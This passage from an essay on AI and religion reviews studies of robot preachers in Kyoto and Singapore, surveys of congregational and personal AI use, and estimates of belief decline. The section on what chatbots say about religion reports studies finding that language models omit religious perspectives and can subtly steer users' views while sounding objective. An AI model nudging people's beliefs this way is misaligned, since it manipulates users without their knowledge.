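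Nobody measured the participants' faith before they read the texts, and people do not always know what has changed their minds. The result may not involve any loss of faith. A Christian who sees God's design in the pores of a leaf will say that the text about it brought her closer to God. If she feels nothing much about a self-adjusting sprinkler, she will give that text a lower score, but her beliefs will be the same as before.

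These objections weaken the explanation more than they weaken the broad patterns. Religion declined more in countries with many robots, and New Zealanders in programming jobs were less likely to believe in God. The small change in individual New Zealanders' belief over time is the best evidence that the work itself matters, but it concerns programming. The factory study and the experiment add little evidence.

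### Robot preachers

AI could also weaken religion by doing the work of priests badly. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues studied a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar, built to resemble the deity of mercy, delivers a 25-minute sermon. They paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen each (about $8) and let them donate some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard a human preacher, 80% donated, compared with 68% of those who had heard Mindar.

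Mindar's listeners were less religious to begin with. Only 39% believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's audience. The gap in donations remained after Jackson and colleagues accounted for belief and earlier gifts, but the two preachers gave different sermons, which could also explain the gap.

At a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot and a human delivered the same text on randomly chosen days. Among the 239 visitors studied, those who heard the robot donated about a quarter less than those who heard the human, and fewer of them agreed to hand out leaflets for the temple. But the study lasted only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result more than the statistics suggest.

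In an online experiment, 274 Christians read the same sermon, which one of the researchers had written. Some believed it was by a preacher and others believed it was by an AI program. When asked to imagine hearing it at their own place of worship, the second group expected to feel one point less committed to their church and their faith, on a ten-point scale, than the first group did.

Jackson and colleagues think listeners look for signs that a preacher really believes. A monk can give such a sign by fasting or giving up marriage, but a robot has nothing to give up, and most people doubt that it can believe anything. If this is right, temples and churches that automate their preaching may lose some support, but human clergy have an advantage that better machines won't easily remove. It would also help explain why people might keep wanting human priests, as Bostrom suggests.

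### How congregations use AI

About two-thirds of roughly 6,000 American congregational leaders surveyed in autumn 2025 said their congregation did not use generative AI at all, according to Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026). Size made the most difference, with 79% of congregations of 50 or fewer weekend worshippers not using it, compared with 24% of those with more than 250. Few leaders gave theology as a reason for not using it, and many more mentioned the environment or ethics.

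Congregations that use AI heavily use it for newsletters, graphics, minutes, translation and background research. They are also the most likely to limit its use, usually by ruling it out for sermons. One leader told Studying Congregations that AI must not do the congregation's thinking or take the place of the Holy Spirit. The experiments with robot preachers also suggest a practical reason for this caution, since a congregation may value a sermon less if it learns that a machine wrote it or produced the first draft.

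Worshippers have mixed feelings too. *Americans split on pastors using AI* (Foley, 2026) reports that the public is divided over whether pastors should use AI to prepare sermons, and that most people doubt it can help anyone understand the Bible. Polling by Barna, an American firm that studies Christianity, found that 94% of Protestant pastors and 83% of practising Christians worried that AI could misinterpret scripture (Christianity Daily, *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*). Yet most pastors do not want AI to avoid difficult theological questions altogether (Mbah, *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*).

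### Believers who ask a chatbot

Many believers use AI for their faith without involving their congregation. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* reports that 48% of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually. They use AI more often than their pastors do and would like guidance about it, but only about 12% of pastors feel equipped to give any, according to Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*. The Christian Post's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that most practising Christians and pastors worry about AI replacing God but use it anyway.

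In the Washington Post article *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, DeSteno (2026) describes his research with Helen Zheng, Liane Young and others. The more religious people were, the more likely they were to think that chatbots have moral authority, and the more often they asked chatbots for moral guidance. This held after the researchers accounted for religious people seeking more moral advice in general. Believers were also more inclined to treat what a chatbot told them as knowledge that God had approved.

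This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Jackson's theory, in which people who turn to AI have less use for God. If AI and religion were rivals, the most devout should be the least willing to take AI's moral advice. In surveys from 2019 and 2020 that Jackson and colleagues analysed, religious people in 20 countries were slightly less likely than others to think AI and robots were good for society. But a person can disapprove of a technology in general and still ask it for moral advice, such as whether to forgive her brother.

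AI more plausibly threatens clergy than belief. In a poll reported by Boulware (2026) in *Survey*, one in three Americans said they trust AI as much as a pastor, though some of them may trust neither very much. Like Cowen, DeSteno expects AI to weaken the authority of religious institutions, because it seems omniscient and objective. A woman who used to ask her minister what a difficult passage meant may now ask a chatbot and remain just as devout. She would still need other people for a funeral, a choir or a loan when her car breaks down.

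It is uncertain how many people do this regularly. *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (DeRose, 2026) describes them as a small but devoted group among AI users, while DeSteno writes that millions seek moral guidance from chatbots. Both can be true, since 2% of 200 million users would be four million people. The polls do not show whether people who ask a chatbot about God then go to church more or less. A beginner who finds services intimidating might use a chatbot to learn what to expect and then attend for the first time, while someone who went mainly to hear the Bible explained might stop going.

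### What chatbots say about religion

Chatbots may also influence belief through the advice they give. Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* reports that researchers tested 14 language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and found that the models often omitted religious perspectives when answering ethical dilemmas. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes two studies suggesting that chatbots can steer people towards or away from religious views even when their answers sound objective.

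Someone who asks how to cope with a father's death might therefore hear about grief counselling and exercise but not about prayer. One such answer would have little effect, but a person who asks for advice every day for twenty years might come to think religion is irrelevant to ordinary problems. This could happen without any awe of the machine. Developers could also reverse the effect. For example, a church could offer its members a chatbot that recommends prayer, just as Koppel's organization built an automated rabbi.

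### If everyone used AI

The New Zealand estimates imply very different effects on belief if AI spread from some workplaces into everyone's life. Suppose 80% of a country's people believe in God and everyone's contact with AI rises by one standard deviation. With the odds ratio of 0.98, estimated from changes within the same person, about 79.7% would still believe. With the ratio of 0.55, from the simple comparison between people, about 69% would. The first estimate is the better guide to the effect of contact, because the second also reflects non-believers who chose programming for other reasons.

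The estimate from the international study is larger. A decline of 3% per decade, if robots caused it, would take the same country from 80% to about 69% in fifty years. That is still much slower than the recent decline in the United States.

None of these figures comes from a society in which nearly everyone talks to a chatbot. Contact with AI could have a stronger effect when people ask it about their illnesses and marriages than when they use it to write software. The effect could also weaken as the novelty wears off, since few people now think of electric light as miraculous. So far there is no sign of a sudden effect on Americans, as the pause in religious decline that Pew found continued while chatbots spread after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

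The end of paid work would also change how people encounter AI. Jackson and colleagues mostly studied people at work, or places where robots worked. In the scenario, nobody would program for a living, and machines would run the factories largely out of sight. People would meet AI mainly at home, as an adviser, doctor, teacher or companion. If the practical-uses theory is right, they should first stop praying for things that AI can provide, such as a diagnosis, and only later pray less for the dead or give thanks less often. Researchers who ask only how often people pray would miss the start of this change, so they would also have to ask what people pray for.
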